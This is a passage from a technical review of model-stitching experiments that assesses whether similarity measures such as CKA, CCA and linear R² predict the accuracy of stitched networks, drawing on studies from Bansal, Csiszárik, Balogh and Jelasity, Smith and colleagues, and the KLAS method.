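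R², which here measures the fit of the current T, had to fall because training began from the least-squares map, which maximises that fit. Cross-entropy had to improve because training minimised it, unless the least-squares map was already the best one for the task. The design did not determine the size of either change. Explained variance fell by at most one percentage point, while the output improved greatly. In terms of the Lipschitz bound, training reduced T's error in directions to which the later layers are sensitive and increased it elsewhere. T may also have produced activations unlike any from the receiver's own early layers (out-of-distribution activations) that still lead to the right answer.

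Training could have raised CKA instead of lowering it, because the least-squares map does not maximise CKA. CCA could not change, since it is invariant to any invertible T. SVCCA jumped up and down as T changed, but on average it did not follow performance either.

All of these scores compare the receiver's activations with the output of T. The similarity between the two original representations, which someone would use to decide whether a stitch is worth trying, stays fixed throughout training. The experiment shows that a better stitching layer can have a lower CKA where the networks are joined, but it doesn't test whether networks stitch better when their original representations have a higher CKA.

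### Lowering CKA on purpose

In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet of three times the standard width to itself. T began as the identity, so the stitched network initially matched the original exactly. They then trained T to minimize both cross-entropy and the CKA between T's output and the original activations. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, successful stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.922, with a standard deviation of 0.098.

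A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and that the next layer's weights give no weight to one of them, n. Let T leave the activations as they are, except that it adds a large multiple of some other direction's activation along n. The next layer computes exactly what it did before, so the network's output does not change. But the new activations vary almost entirely along n, and as the multiple grows, CKA with the original activations falls towards

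1 / √100 = 0.1

This T is invertible, so another linear map can undo it, and the R² of the best linear map between the altered and original activations is still 1. The same is true of the T in the experiment if it stayed invertible. The result is therefore a counterexample for CKA but not for linear R².

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a change that is not linear. They took two copies of the same representation and, in one of them, moved a group of points a distance c in a fixed direction. Let S be the points that stay in place, and ρ their share of the total. As c grows,

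CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √d

where x runs over all the original activations, with their mean subtracted, and d is the participation ratio, here an estimate of how many directions the representation uses. Once the groups are far apart, the table of dot products for the altered copy reflects almost nothing except which group each input belongs to.

The formula also applies when only one point moves. CKA subtracts the mean, so moving one point away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it, and ρ is one divided by the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, d = 100 and an outlier whose original activations were of typical length, CKA falls to about 0.001, although the other 9,999 points are in the same place in both copies. Stitching would hardly suffer, because a single input has almost no effect on average accuracy. Moving a large group need not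 matter either. Davari and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary separates the two groups, one can be moved in a direction that preserves both the boundary and its margins, while CKA falls by the amount the formula gives. They also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA in trained networks without substantially changing their behaviour.

These constructed cases prove that stitching can succeed without high CKA, but they don't show how often CKA misleads when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that few studies have looked at how representational and functional similarity are related. Outliers do occur naturally, though. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant data points caused the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

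### Variance and usefulness

In the example with B = (10u, v), the task needed a signal that had little variance. Csiszárik and colleagues tested for such signals in trained networks by restricting the rank of T, the number of independent directions its output can use. On Tiny-10 they compared two kinds of stitching layer at ranks 4, 8 and 16. One was the best least-squares map of that rank, which keeps the directions that explain the most variance in the receiver. The other was a bottleneck of the same rank, trained on the task loss.

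At equal rank, training on the task loss gave higher accuracy than least-squares fitting. In the extreme case of the u and v example, where the source and receiver are both (10u, v), the best rank-1 least-squares map keeps u, with an R² of 0.99 and accuracy no better than chance. Training on the task loss would keep v, with an R² of 0.01 and perfect accuracy. The gap was smaller in the trained networks, but it means the directions with the most variance were not always the ones the later layers needed. This is a particular problem for SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions before comparing representations.

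*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by deleting principal components from a representation and measuring how much accuracy a linear probe lost. CKA and CCA tracked this loss poorly, and Procrustes distance tracked it better. Davari and colleagues add that CKA changed too little when the deleted components had low variance, even when the probe lost significant accuracy.

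A further experiment made T sparse by adding a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Without the penalty, relative accuracy was 94.6% for direct matching and 97.7% for task-loss matching. It fell to 63.6% and 91.7% with about 80% of the weights at zero, and to 11.6% and 77.4% with about 97% at zero. The fewer connections T has, the more it matters which ones it keeps, and regression error was a poor criterion for choosing them.

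### Different training, compatible layers

Bansal and colleagues used networks that differed in more than their random initializations. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and all of them used task-loss matching.

In the simplest comparison, Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data. They tried ResNets of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. At every layer they tested, the stitched network's error was within about three percentage points of the original's. This also held when the two networks shared no training images. They called this property stitching connectivity and conjectured that it holds for almost any two networks trained by the same standard procedure.

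They contrast this with CKA, which they say varies between random starts and sometimes reaches 0. For this they cite an earlier study of very wide and very deep networks, so the low CKA values and the successful stitches come from different pairs of networks. A few dominant data points strongly affected CKA in those large networks, so outliers may partly explain the low values.

The comparison of supervised and self-supervised training is better matched. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, and only a linear classifier on top of it is trained with labels afterwards. Bansal and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, and another with labels from the start. CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, and was lower than between two supervised networks. Yet stitching them in either direction lowered accuracy by at most three percentage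 points, about as much as stitching two supervised networks. On ImageNet, stitching three self-supervised networks into a supervised one also worked at every layer, lowering accuracy by up to five points.

Someone relying on the low CKA here would have wrongly expected the stitch to fail. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network differ mainly in directions that are irrelevant to classification. A linear difference in the scale of those directions could also lower CKA without affecting the stitch, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Linear R² for the same layers would have helped, since R² is unaffected by such differences in the source.

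Unexpectedly, the first few layers of an untrained source with random weights could be stitched into a trained ResNet-18 with little loss of accuracy, and CKA between the two networks was also high at those layers. The untrained source's late layers were a poor substitute. Bansal and colleagues trained other sources only to distinguish animals from objects, or on labels of which 10% or 50% were random. The first half of each worked as well as the standard network's. Only the source trained on entirely random labels did worse.

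Agreement between CKA and stitching may also depend on the inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared the two on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. The study used ordinary test images and also images generated so that the source network represents them in the same way as the test images. CKA on the generated images could differ considerably from the functional similarity measured by stitching.

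### Stronger sources in weaker receivers

A stitched network sometimes outperforms the receiver. Bansal and colleagues took the early layers of ResNet-18s trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched them into a receiver trained on 10,000. The source trained on 25,000 images improved the receiver's performance. The source trained on 10,000 served as a control, because any gain from the extra training of the stitching map T would have appeared there too.

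The same happened with longer training and with greater width. A source from epoch 160 of training improved a receiver from epoch 80, and the early layers of a wider network improved a narrower one. The reverse did not hold for width, an example of the asymmetry for which Almudévar and Ortega later gave a formal account. CKA gave no consistent indication of any of these gains:

| Networks compared | Linear CKA | Result of stitching |
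| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images | as low as 0 at some layers | more data in the source improved the receiver |
| A quarter of and twice the standard width | 0.7 to 0.9 | a wider source improved the receiver |
| Stopped after 80 and 160 epochs | high | a longer-trained source improved the receiver |

Similar gains came with CKA scores from near 0 to near 1, so CKA did not indicate whether the networks were compatible. It also could not have indicated which network was better, because it is symmetric.

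Gains at late layers are less surprising than gains at early ones, because a stitch near the output is close to a linear probe of the source. The results for middle layers are more informative. The amount of training data made the largest difference there, while all the sources did about equally well in the first few layers. Bansal and colleagues used this to predict which layers need little data. They trained the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The network's accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of a network trained entirely on the full dataset.

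*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) found a larger gain from stitching two transformers that identify which jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. One network, ParT, takes every particle in the jet as input. The other, Lund-ParT, has nearly the same architecture but takes a summary that leaves out many of the particles. When set to accept half of the top-quark jets, ParT wrongly accepted one in 291 other jets and Lund-ParT one in 136, which correspond to background rejections of 291 and 136.

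Each network has six main blocks. When ParT supplied the first five, along with the step that condenses a jet into 128 numbers, the stitched network had a rejection of about 266, nearly twice the receiver's own. With only the first block from ParT, rejection was about 59. Stitching ParT to itself at the same point gave only about 84, so most of the drop came from condensing the jet so early.

In the other direction, CKA rose from 0.76 after the first block to 0.93 after the fifth, but rejection rose only from 128 to 136, less than half of what ParT achieves with its own early layers. Rai and Ganguly conclude that rising similarity did not lead to better transfer. But with ParT as the source, rejection rose steeply over the same blocks, even though the CKA values were the same.

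The comparison also depends on the performance measure. A common alternative is AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background (non-top) jet. When Lund-ParT supplied the early layers, AUC was between 99.1% and 99.2% of ParT's own at every depth, so there was almost no variation for a similarity score to predict. The missing information affected only about 0.6% of the background jets.

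One or two principal components captured nearly all the variance in each network's representation, which may explain why CKA was high while this information was missing. Rai and Ganguly then retrained Lund-ParT on a fuller record of each jet. After the fifth block, its CKA with ParT rose only from 0.934 to 0.960, while the rejection achieved by stitching it into ParT rose from 136 to 242.

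## Whether a successful stitch shows that representations are alike

The experiments so far use stitched accuracy as the outcome a similarity score should predict. If two very different representations can also be stitched successfully, a score that fails to predict accuracy may still measure similarity correctly.

### Stitches between distant layers

Most early studies joined layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every residual block (a few layers with a shortcut around them) of one network to every block of another. They used 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers, each with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. When the two layers' grids differed in size, the stitching layer also resized the grid.

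They expected each source layer to stitch well into only one or two receiver layers at about the same depth. Instead, each stitched well into every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even when the two were far apart. Stitching an early source layer into a late receiver layer worked much less well. The pattern was the same whether a ResNet-18 was stitched into a ResNet-34 or the reverse. Untrained control networks mostly gave low accuracy.

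Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may keep everything the receiver needs, which could be as little as the image's class. Alternatively, the stitching layer may produce activations that differ from the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer, which they called the hacking hypothesis. To test this hypothesis, they compared how far the outputs of task-loss matching and direct matching were from the receiver's own activations. The output of task-loss matching was usually further away, but not by as much or as consistently as they had predicted, so they left the question open.

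### Matching a layer to itself

Balogh and Jelasity turned this observation into two sanity checks. The first uses self-stitching, which stitches a network to itself. Joining an early layer to a later one skips the layers in between, and joining a late layer to an earlier one runs some layers twice. Joining a layer to itself only inserts a stitching layer, which can leave the network's output unchanged. A sensible measure should therefore rate each layer as most similar to itself. The second check, which Kornblith and colleagues used for CKA, tests whether a measure can find a layer's counterpart in another network of the same design.

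They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The ResNets have 8 blocks to compare and the transformers have 12. They started each stitching layer from the direct match and then trained it on the task loss for 30 epochs. The table gives the share of cases in which each method picked the right layer. Direct matching appears twice, scored once by its regression error and once by the accuracy of the stitched network.

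| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, ViT-Ti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Direct matching, regression error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
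| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Random choice | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Task-loss matching failed to pick the layer itself in 29 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 91 of 120 for the transformers. CKA and regression error can't fail this check, because they give identical representations the best possible score. Task-loss matching also had a good chance of passing, since the direct match between a layer and itself is the identity, but in the failed cases training then made another layer's stitch more accurate than the layer's own.

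The check between networks is harder. On ResNets, CKA and regression error did well, but PWCCA did no better than chance. Every method did poorly on the transformers, perhaps because each transformer block adds its output to a running sum, which makes neighbouring layers too alike to tell apart.

Both checks pick a single winner, and tiny differences in accuracy can decide it. In Balogh and Jelasity's results for self-stitched ResNet-18s, all 36 combinations in which the source layer was as deep as the receiver layer or deeper had a relative accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00. Stitching the last block into the first gave 1.00, even though the image then passed through nearly the whole network twice. Near-ties therefore explain part of the failure, but they are also a problem in themselves, because no similarity measure can predict differences in accuracy this small.

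Requiring a good stitch in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega recommend, removes many of the odd results. Stitching the first block into the last gave a relative accuracy of only 0.40, the lower of the two directions for that pair. Neighbouring layers remain hard to separate. For example, the seventh and eighth blocks each stitched into the other with a relative accuracy of 1.00.

### Out-of-distribution activations

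Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching succeeds between distant layers by producing out-of-distribution activations. To find out, they trained a detector for each receiver layer. The detector is itself a full image classifier, except that it takes the layer's activations as input instead of an image. If it gives class j the score zⱼ, its energy is

energy = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A high score for any class makes the energy low. After training the detector to classify the activations, they trained it further to give low energy to activations from CIFAR-like images and high energy to those from 300,000 unrelated images. They then used it to compare the stitching layer's output with the receiver's own activations. The comparison gives an AUC, which here is the probability that a random stitched activation has higher energy than a random genuine one. At 0.5 the detector does no better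 than chance, and at 1 it separates the two perfectly.

With task-loss matching, the detector separated stitched activations from real ones perfectly or almost perfectly for many pairs of layers. When the last ResNet block was stitched into the first, the AUC was 1.00, even though the stitched network was as accurate as the original. The sixth block stitched to itself had an AUC of 0.89, even though training had started from the identity. The eighth block stitched into the seventh had an AUC of 0.10, which also indicates a difference, because the detector scored the stitched activations as more typical than the real ones.

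With direct matching, by contrast, activations looked unusual only in stitched networks with low accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity also built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout. Its distant layers still stitched well under task-loss matching and produced unusual activations, so resizing the grid was not the cause.

These results support the hacking hypothesis for distant layers, but not for every surprising success. The fifth block stitched into the fourth with a relative accuracy of 0.99 and an AUC of 0.51, so the detector could not distinguish the stitched activations from the receiver's own. The detector also shows only that many of the successes occur with unusual activations, not that the successes depend on them.

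### Networks that use different information

Even normal-looking activations might represent something different in each network. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by controlling what each network could learn. They added coloured backgrounds to the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They trained one ResNet-18 to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to name the colour while the digit varied at random. They trained a third only on plain patches of colour.

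They then trained and tested the stitching layers on images in which each digit always had the same colour, so either cue gave the right answer. Every source stitched successfully into the digit network at every layer they tried. The digit network alone scored 97.8% on these images. When the colour network supplied the layers before the first residual block, the stitched network scored 99.9%. The reverse stitch, from the digit network into the colour network, reached 100% at the same point, so requiring success in both directions would not have revealed the difference between the two networks.

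The colour network might still have passed on some information about the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched the patch network into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch only on plain colour patches, which contained no digits. The stitched network assigned 100% of the patches to their designated classes, while the receiver's accuracy on digits was 99.0%.

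An untrained source also reached 100% in this test, so a source can pass on a usable signal without having learned anything. Bansal and colleagues had used untrained sources to check that a stitching layer was not too powerful, but here the colours were so easy to separate that a linear probe could read them perfectly from an untrained ResNet-18.

Next, Smith and colleagues removed the source network. They drew one random point per class in the space of the receiver's activations and scattered examples around each point. A stitching layer trained on this clustered noise could make the digit network assign each cluster to its class. They repeated this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 clusters for its 1,000 classes. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest stitching points, 96.6% at the third and 100% after that. The ResNet-50's own accuracy on real photographs is 76.1%.

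They also stitched a digit network to itself after shifting all the labels by one, so that the right answer for an image of a 7 was 8. The stitch worked well at later layers. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the two sides encode the same information. If it did, the network would have to encode a 7 the same way as an 8, but it tells the two apart almost perfectly.

Their experiments with different tasks and kinds of data are less decisive:

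| Source → receiver | Earliest stitch | Latest stitch | Accuracy to beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet → ImageNet with altered textures | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet with altered textures → ordinary ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes → ten kinds of birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

The network trained on altered textures had to rely on shape, while networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs tend to rely on texture. Stitching worked from the texture network into the shape network but not in the other direction. Smith and colleagues think this is because the shape network was less accurate before stitching.

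In the birdsong experiment, the source processed photographs and the receiver had learned to classify images of sound. The stitch beat the receiver's own accuracy only at the last point, just before the final linear layer. Insulla and colleagues showed that a stitch at that point is close to a linear probe of the source, so its success is almost no evidence about the receiver. The experiments with colours and noise are stronger evidence because stitching also worked at points where much of the receiver remained.

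### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. By the later layers of a classifier, the activations for images of one class lie close together and away from those of other classes. A short calculation shows why this is sufficient. Suppose that the source places inputs of class k near a centre aₖ, and let bₖ be any activation that the receiver's later layers assign to class k. An affine stitching layer can move every centre to its target if it has a matrix M with

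(aₖ − a₁)M = bₖ − b₁ for k = 2, 3, …, K

together with a constant that sends a₁ to b₁. Such an M exists whenever the K − 1 differences on the left are linearly independent. With ten classes there are only nine differences, so ten random points in a layer with hundreds of neurons will almost certainly do.

An input at aₖ + e ends up at bₖ + eM. The receiver still assigns it to class k if eM is too small to push the activation across a class boundary. The clusters therefore have to be tight, but they can be based on anything, such as shape, colour, birdsong or random numbers. The targets can also be in any order, so shifting the labels does no harm.

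A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than this calculation assumes, because it must apply the same map at every grid position. This may be one reason noise did not stitch into the earliest layers of the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped. They also tested whether the clusters need to be tight by spreading the noise more widely. As expected, accuracy with the digit receiver fell when the cluster radius doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, but only from 99.7% to 96.0%.

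Clustering also accounts for the pattern Hernandez and colleagues found. A late source layer has already separated the classes, so the stitching layer can move the clusters to positions in an early receiver layer's space that the rest of the receiver classifies correctly. An early source layer has not yet separated the classes, and too few layers remain after a late receiver layer to separate them.

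Geometric similarity measures can miss the same differences. If a colour network and a digit network each form ten tight, equally spaced clusters for the same ten groups of images, their tables of dot products are proportional. Linear CKA and linear R² are then both 1, and the stitch works. Similarity correctly predicts stitched accuracy here, but neither shows that the networks use different cues. Detecting this difference would require images in which the cues conflict, such as a 7 on the background that normally goes with a 3. Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which RSA also failed to distinguish networks that encoded different features.

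### What success and failure are evidence for

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that a successful task-loss stitch is weak evidence that two representations are similar, while a failed one is good evidence that they are not. The reasoning is that task-loss matching searches all affine maps for the one that works best. If even that map fails, no affine map can reproduce the receiver's activations from the source's closely enough for the later layers to work.

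This holds only if training finds the best map, and it sometimes does not. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stitched two large vision models together near the input. The stitched model reached 25.1% accuracy on a satellite-image task when training began from a random stitching layer, and 51.7% when the layer was first trained to reproduce the receiver's final output. The stitching layer was a small nonlinear network, but with affine layers too, a failure is convincing only if training fails from several starting points.

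Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching for measuring similarity, partly because its scores tracked the accuracy of linear probes well. Direct matching would avoid some of the strangest results. If a digit network were stitched to itself, direct matching would return the identity, which gets almost every shifted label wrong. With plain colour patches, it would copy the greyscale network's own response to them, and nothing would lead that network to connect red with any particular digit.

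However, direct matching can't detect that two networks use different cues if those cues always occur together. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* tested a source that had learned to recognise CIFAR-10 classes from coloured pixels added to the images. The source did little better than chance on images without the pixels, but on images with them it stitched well at deep layers into a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. This held for direct matching, training on the true labels, training on the receiver's outputs, and functional latent alignment, which matches the receiver's activations at several later layers.

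The study proposes a stricter test. For each training image, it generates a second image by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the source represents it almost exactly like the original. A receiver that relies on other features usually represents the two images differently. The study then trains the stitching layer to reproduce the intact receiver's responses to the generated images, and tests the stitched network on ordinary images. If the receiver responds to the generated images differently from the originals, the stitching layer learns the wrong mapping and the stitched network performs poorly.

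Under this procedure, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver quickly fell to chance for the source that relied on coloured pixels, but fell less for a source that differed from the receiver only in its random initialization. The method needs a target that comes from the receiver, because training on the true labels alone gives the stitching layer no information about how the receiver responds to the generated images. For one larger vision transformer, the version of the method that matches the receiver's outputs could not find a good stitch even between the network and itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* acknowledges that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking any of these methods.

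*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) still interprets successful stitches as evidence of substantial shared structure. It stitched together networks that predict the results of actions, and counted how often a planner using the stitched network reached its goal. Many pairs did well in a simple maze. Planning requires more detailed predictions than choosing among ten labels does, so separate clusters alone would probably not be enough. But success in a simple maze may require only part of what each network encodes.

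### Stitching to build a working network

Stitching can still be useful for building networks, since someone who wants an accurate network from existing parts may not care whether the receiver gets unusual activations. But accuracy does not show that the representations are similar, and Balogh and Jelasity note that practical successes need not depend on similar representations. This distinction is easy to miss. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, a method for choosing efficient stitched networks, describe Balogh and Jelasity as advocating task-loss matching, but Balogh and Jelasity favour direct matching.

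Some systems that answer questions about images use two large vision models side by side, which doubles the resources needed to process each image. Mai and colleagues used stitching to let the two models share layers. Sharing the first 14 layers and keeping 9 separate for each model achieved 84% of the benefit of the second model with 40% extra resources. Sharing 22 layers and keeping one separate for each model achieved 45% of the benefit with 4.3% extra.

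A gain in accuracy needs a control, because the stitching layer can adapt the network to new data. When Smith and colleagues stitched their digit network to itself before the first residual block, its accuracy on the coloured images rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, although the stitch added nothing from another network. The same effect can produce contradictory rankings. The digit network and the colour-patch network each improved when stitched to the other's early layers, so each appeared to be better than the other.

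Mai and colleagues used self-stitching as a control, inserting the same trainable layer into each of their two vision models separately and training it on the same data. The combination of the two models still did better than either self-stitched model, so the extra layer could not explain the whole gain.

A stitched network's high test accuracy can also depend on accidental cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* joined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to one trained on CIFAR-10, and trained the stitching layer on images with coloured pixels that revealed the class. Neither network's training images had such pixels, but the stitching layer learned to use them. Swapping the pixel patterns between classes made the stitched network agree less with the receiver.

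## Correlations across many pairs of layers

The experiments so far involve few networks, and researchers built or trained several of these specifically so that similarity would not track accuracy. The experiments show that a similarity score can be misleading, but not how often this happens. Estimating how often requires a large collection of ordinary layer pairs, with a similarity score and a measured outcome for each pair.

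### 12,459 stitches between image classifiers

Almudévar and Ortega assembled the largest collection. They trained five fully connected and six convolutional architectures on each of five image datasets and added three standard ResNets for ImageNet, for a total of 58 networks. Within each dataset, they stitched every major layer of one network into every major layer of another, but they did not stitch fully connected networks to convolutional ones.

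For each of the 12,459 combinations, they measured reconstruction similarity, which equals linear R² for affine maps, and relative accuracy under task-loss matching. They repeated both measurements with the maps restricted to rotations, and again with rotations plus one overall change of scale.

They then plotted the probability that relative accuracy exceeds 0.95 at each level of reconstruction similarity. For all three sets of maps, this probability approached 1 as similarity did. But relative accuracy was often above 0.95 at low similarity too, so only high similarity reliably predicted whether a stitch would work.

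The result for high scores goes beyond the sufficiency theorem, which covers only lossless maps. In the example with u and v, the similarity was 0.99 but accuracy was no better than chance. Such cases must have been rare among these networks, or the probability would have stayed below 1.

Some of the agreement at high scores comes from the design, however. The number of comparisons matches a full grid in which each network is also paired with itself. Based on the layer counts of each architecture, 2,949 comparisons, nearly a quarter of the total, are between two layers of the same network. In 353 of these, a layer is compared with itself, so reconstruction is perfect and a stitching layer that changes nothing gives a relative accuracy of 1. Almudévar and Ortega do not show the curve without these same-network pairs, so it may overstate how reliable a high score is between separately trained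 networks.

The 0.95 cut-off also discards information about how accurate each stitch is. A stitch with a relative accuracy of 0.94 counts as a failure, just like one with 0.10. The curve therefore shows the chance of passing the cut-off at a given similarity, but not the accuracy to expect.

Almudévar and Ortega also stitched each pair of layers in the same grid in both directions and compared the relative accuracies. The difference was most often near zero, but for many pairs it was large. A symmetric score such as CKA has the same value in both directions, so for those pairs it must be wrong about at least one of them.

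Almudévar and Ortega also compared two tasks on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are sorted into 100 classes and into 20 broader groups. They took networks trained on the 100 classes, gave them a new linear output layer for the 20 groups, and measured relative accuracy on both tasks. It was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes, even though the representations, and therefore the similarity scores, were the same. A similarity threshold that separates good stitches from bad ones on a detailed task will therefore be too strict on an easier one.

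The close fit between CKA and reconstruction under rotation and scaling also comes from this grid. That comparison measured regression error and included only fully connected networks, so it is not evidence that CKA predicts stitched accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega did not plot CKA against relative accuracy. Their grid also contains no transformers and no networks trained without labels.

### KLAS: forecasting the accuracy of stitched transformers

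Sanyal and colleagues compared similarity scores with stitched accuracy because their method, KLAS, has to select which stitches are worth training. KLAS joins the early layers of a small network to the later layers of a larger one, to get a network with intermediate computation and accuracy. Their main test used Swin, a family of image transformers. Swin-Tiny has 12 blocks, and Swin-Small and Swin-Base have 24 each, which gives 1,152 ways to pair a block of a smaller network with a block of a larger one.

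The KLAS score compares what two blocks would predict about the image. Sanyal and colleagues attach a linear probe to every block and train it to name the image's class, so that each probe turns an image into a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Let pᵢ be the probabilities from the probe on source block i, and let qⱼ be those from the probe on receiver block j. The first part of the score is the average KL divergence between them:

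Ω(i, j) = average over images of Σ pᵢ(c) log( pᵢ(c) / qⱼ(c) )

where the sum runs over the classes c. If there were only two classes, and the source probe gave them 0.8 and 0.2 where the receiver probe gave 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence for that image would be about 0.04. It is zero when the probabilities agree exactly.

The second part involves only the receiver. It is the average divergence between the predictions from block j and those from the block after it:

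Σ(j) = average over images of KL( qⱼ ‖ qⱼ₊₁ )

A large value means that the next block changes the predictions considerably. The score is the ratio of the two:

Γ(i, j) = Ω(i, j) / Σ(j)

A lower Γ is better. Suppose one stitch has Ω = 0.04 and Σ = 0.20, and another has Ω = 0.02 and Σ = 0.04. The first gets a Γ of 0.2 and the second 0.5, so KLAS ranks the first higher even though its two blocks differ more. Sanyal and colleagues reason that a block which changes its input a lot has more capacity to compensate for a mismatch. This is plausible if training can adjust that block, but a frozen block might just as easily amplify the mismatch.

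They then correlated several scores with the accuracy drop, which is the receiver's accuracy minus the stitched network's. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the two rankings agree.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| CKA within each class, then averaged | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Squared difference between activations, with no map | 0.42 | 0.37 |
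| CKA | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Γ from probes trained on shuffled labels | 0.19 | 0.16 |

In a straight-line fit, Γ accounts for 71% of the variation in accuracy drop and CKA for 8%. These figures are the squared Pearson correlations.

Even the direction of the CKA result is uncertain. Γ and the squared difference are distances, so they should correlate positively with the accuracy drop if they predict it well. CKA is a similarity, so its correlation should be negative. Sanyal and colleagues report 0.28 for CKA without a minus sign and do not explain their sign convention. They may have used 1 − CKA or dropped the signs. If they did neither, pairs with higher CKA tended to lose more accuracy.

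They also tested how well each score recovered a set of stitches from Swin-Tiny to Swin-Base that had worked well. KL divergence recovered 88.9% of the set, direct matching 33.3%, the squared difference 27.8% and CKA 5.5%. These percentages are all multiples of one eighteenth, so the set probably contained 18 stitches, of which CKA found one. SN-Net, an earlier method that pairs blocks by position without using their activations, recovered 61.1%. But the set also came from pairing blocks by position, so recovery measures agreement with one good set of stitches, and there may be others.

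A more practical test is to select stitches with each score, train them, and measure the area under the curve of accuracy against computation, as Sanyal and colleagues did. KLAS reached 0.895, SN-Net 0.835, CKA 0.812 and direct matching 0.764. Selecting with CKA therefore gave better stitches than direct matching, even though CKA found fewer of the reference set, but both did worse than SN-Net, which simply pairs blocks by position.

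Most of KLAS's advantage over SN-Net came from the choice of networks. SN-Net joins Tiny to Small and Small to Base, while KLAS joins Tiny directly to Base, based on a comparison of the complete networks' final outputs. When Sanyal and colleagues made KLAS use the same pairs of networks as SN-Net, so that only the choice of blocks differed, KLAS's area was 0.842 and SN-Net's was 0.835. For DeiT, another family of image transformers, the areas were 0.743 and 0.731. Choosing blocks by KLAS's measure, which had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy drop, was thus only slightly better than choosing them by position.

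### How far the KLAS result extends

The correlations come from a single family of networks, and the source was always smaller than the receiver. Sanyal and colleagues also measured accuracy after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, which they describe in one place as training only the stitching layers and in another as fine-tuning the stitched network. If the original weights changed too, accuracy partly measured how well training could repair a stitch rather than how well two frozen halves fit together.

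Γ also uses information that CKA doesn't, because its probes are trained on class labels and its denominator depends on the receiver's next block. Sanyal and colleagues don't report a correlation for Ω alone, so one can't tell how much the denominator contributes. They also tried choosing the stitches with the lowest KL divergence, which did worse than SN-Net on both Swin and DeiT. That result doesn't isolate the denominator's effect, because KLAS both divides by Σ and spreads its choices over 20 ranges of compute.

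The shuffled-label control was meant to remove class information while preserving the structure of the features. But a linear probe can learn almost nothing from random labels on a dataset as large as ImageNet, so its predictions will be nearly the same for every image. The low correlation of 0.19 confirms that the probes must be trained on real labels. It is weaker evidence about the geometry of the features, because that geometry barely affects the predictions of probes trained on random labels.

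Access to labels is not enough to make a score good. Sanyal and colleagues also ranked stitches by the cross-entropy of the source's probe, which measures how well the class can be read from the source block and uses no information about the receiver. This ranking recovered 22.2% of the reference stitches and reached an area of 0.802, slightly below CKA. The comparison with the receiver's predictions therefore seems to matter as well.

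The improvement from computing CKA within each class is harder to interpret. Sanyal and colleagues present this method as a way to add label information, but it also removes the differences between class averages, which dominate the later layers of a classifier, leaving only the differences among images of the same class. Smith and colleagues' experiments suggest that a stitching layer needs the class clusters. If so, removing them should have made the prediction worse, but the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Fine-tuning may explain this if it favours networks that also agree on differences within classes, but Sanyal and colleagues did not test that.

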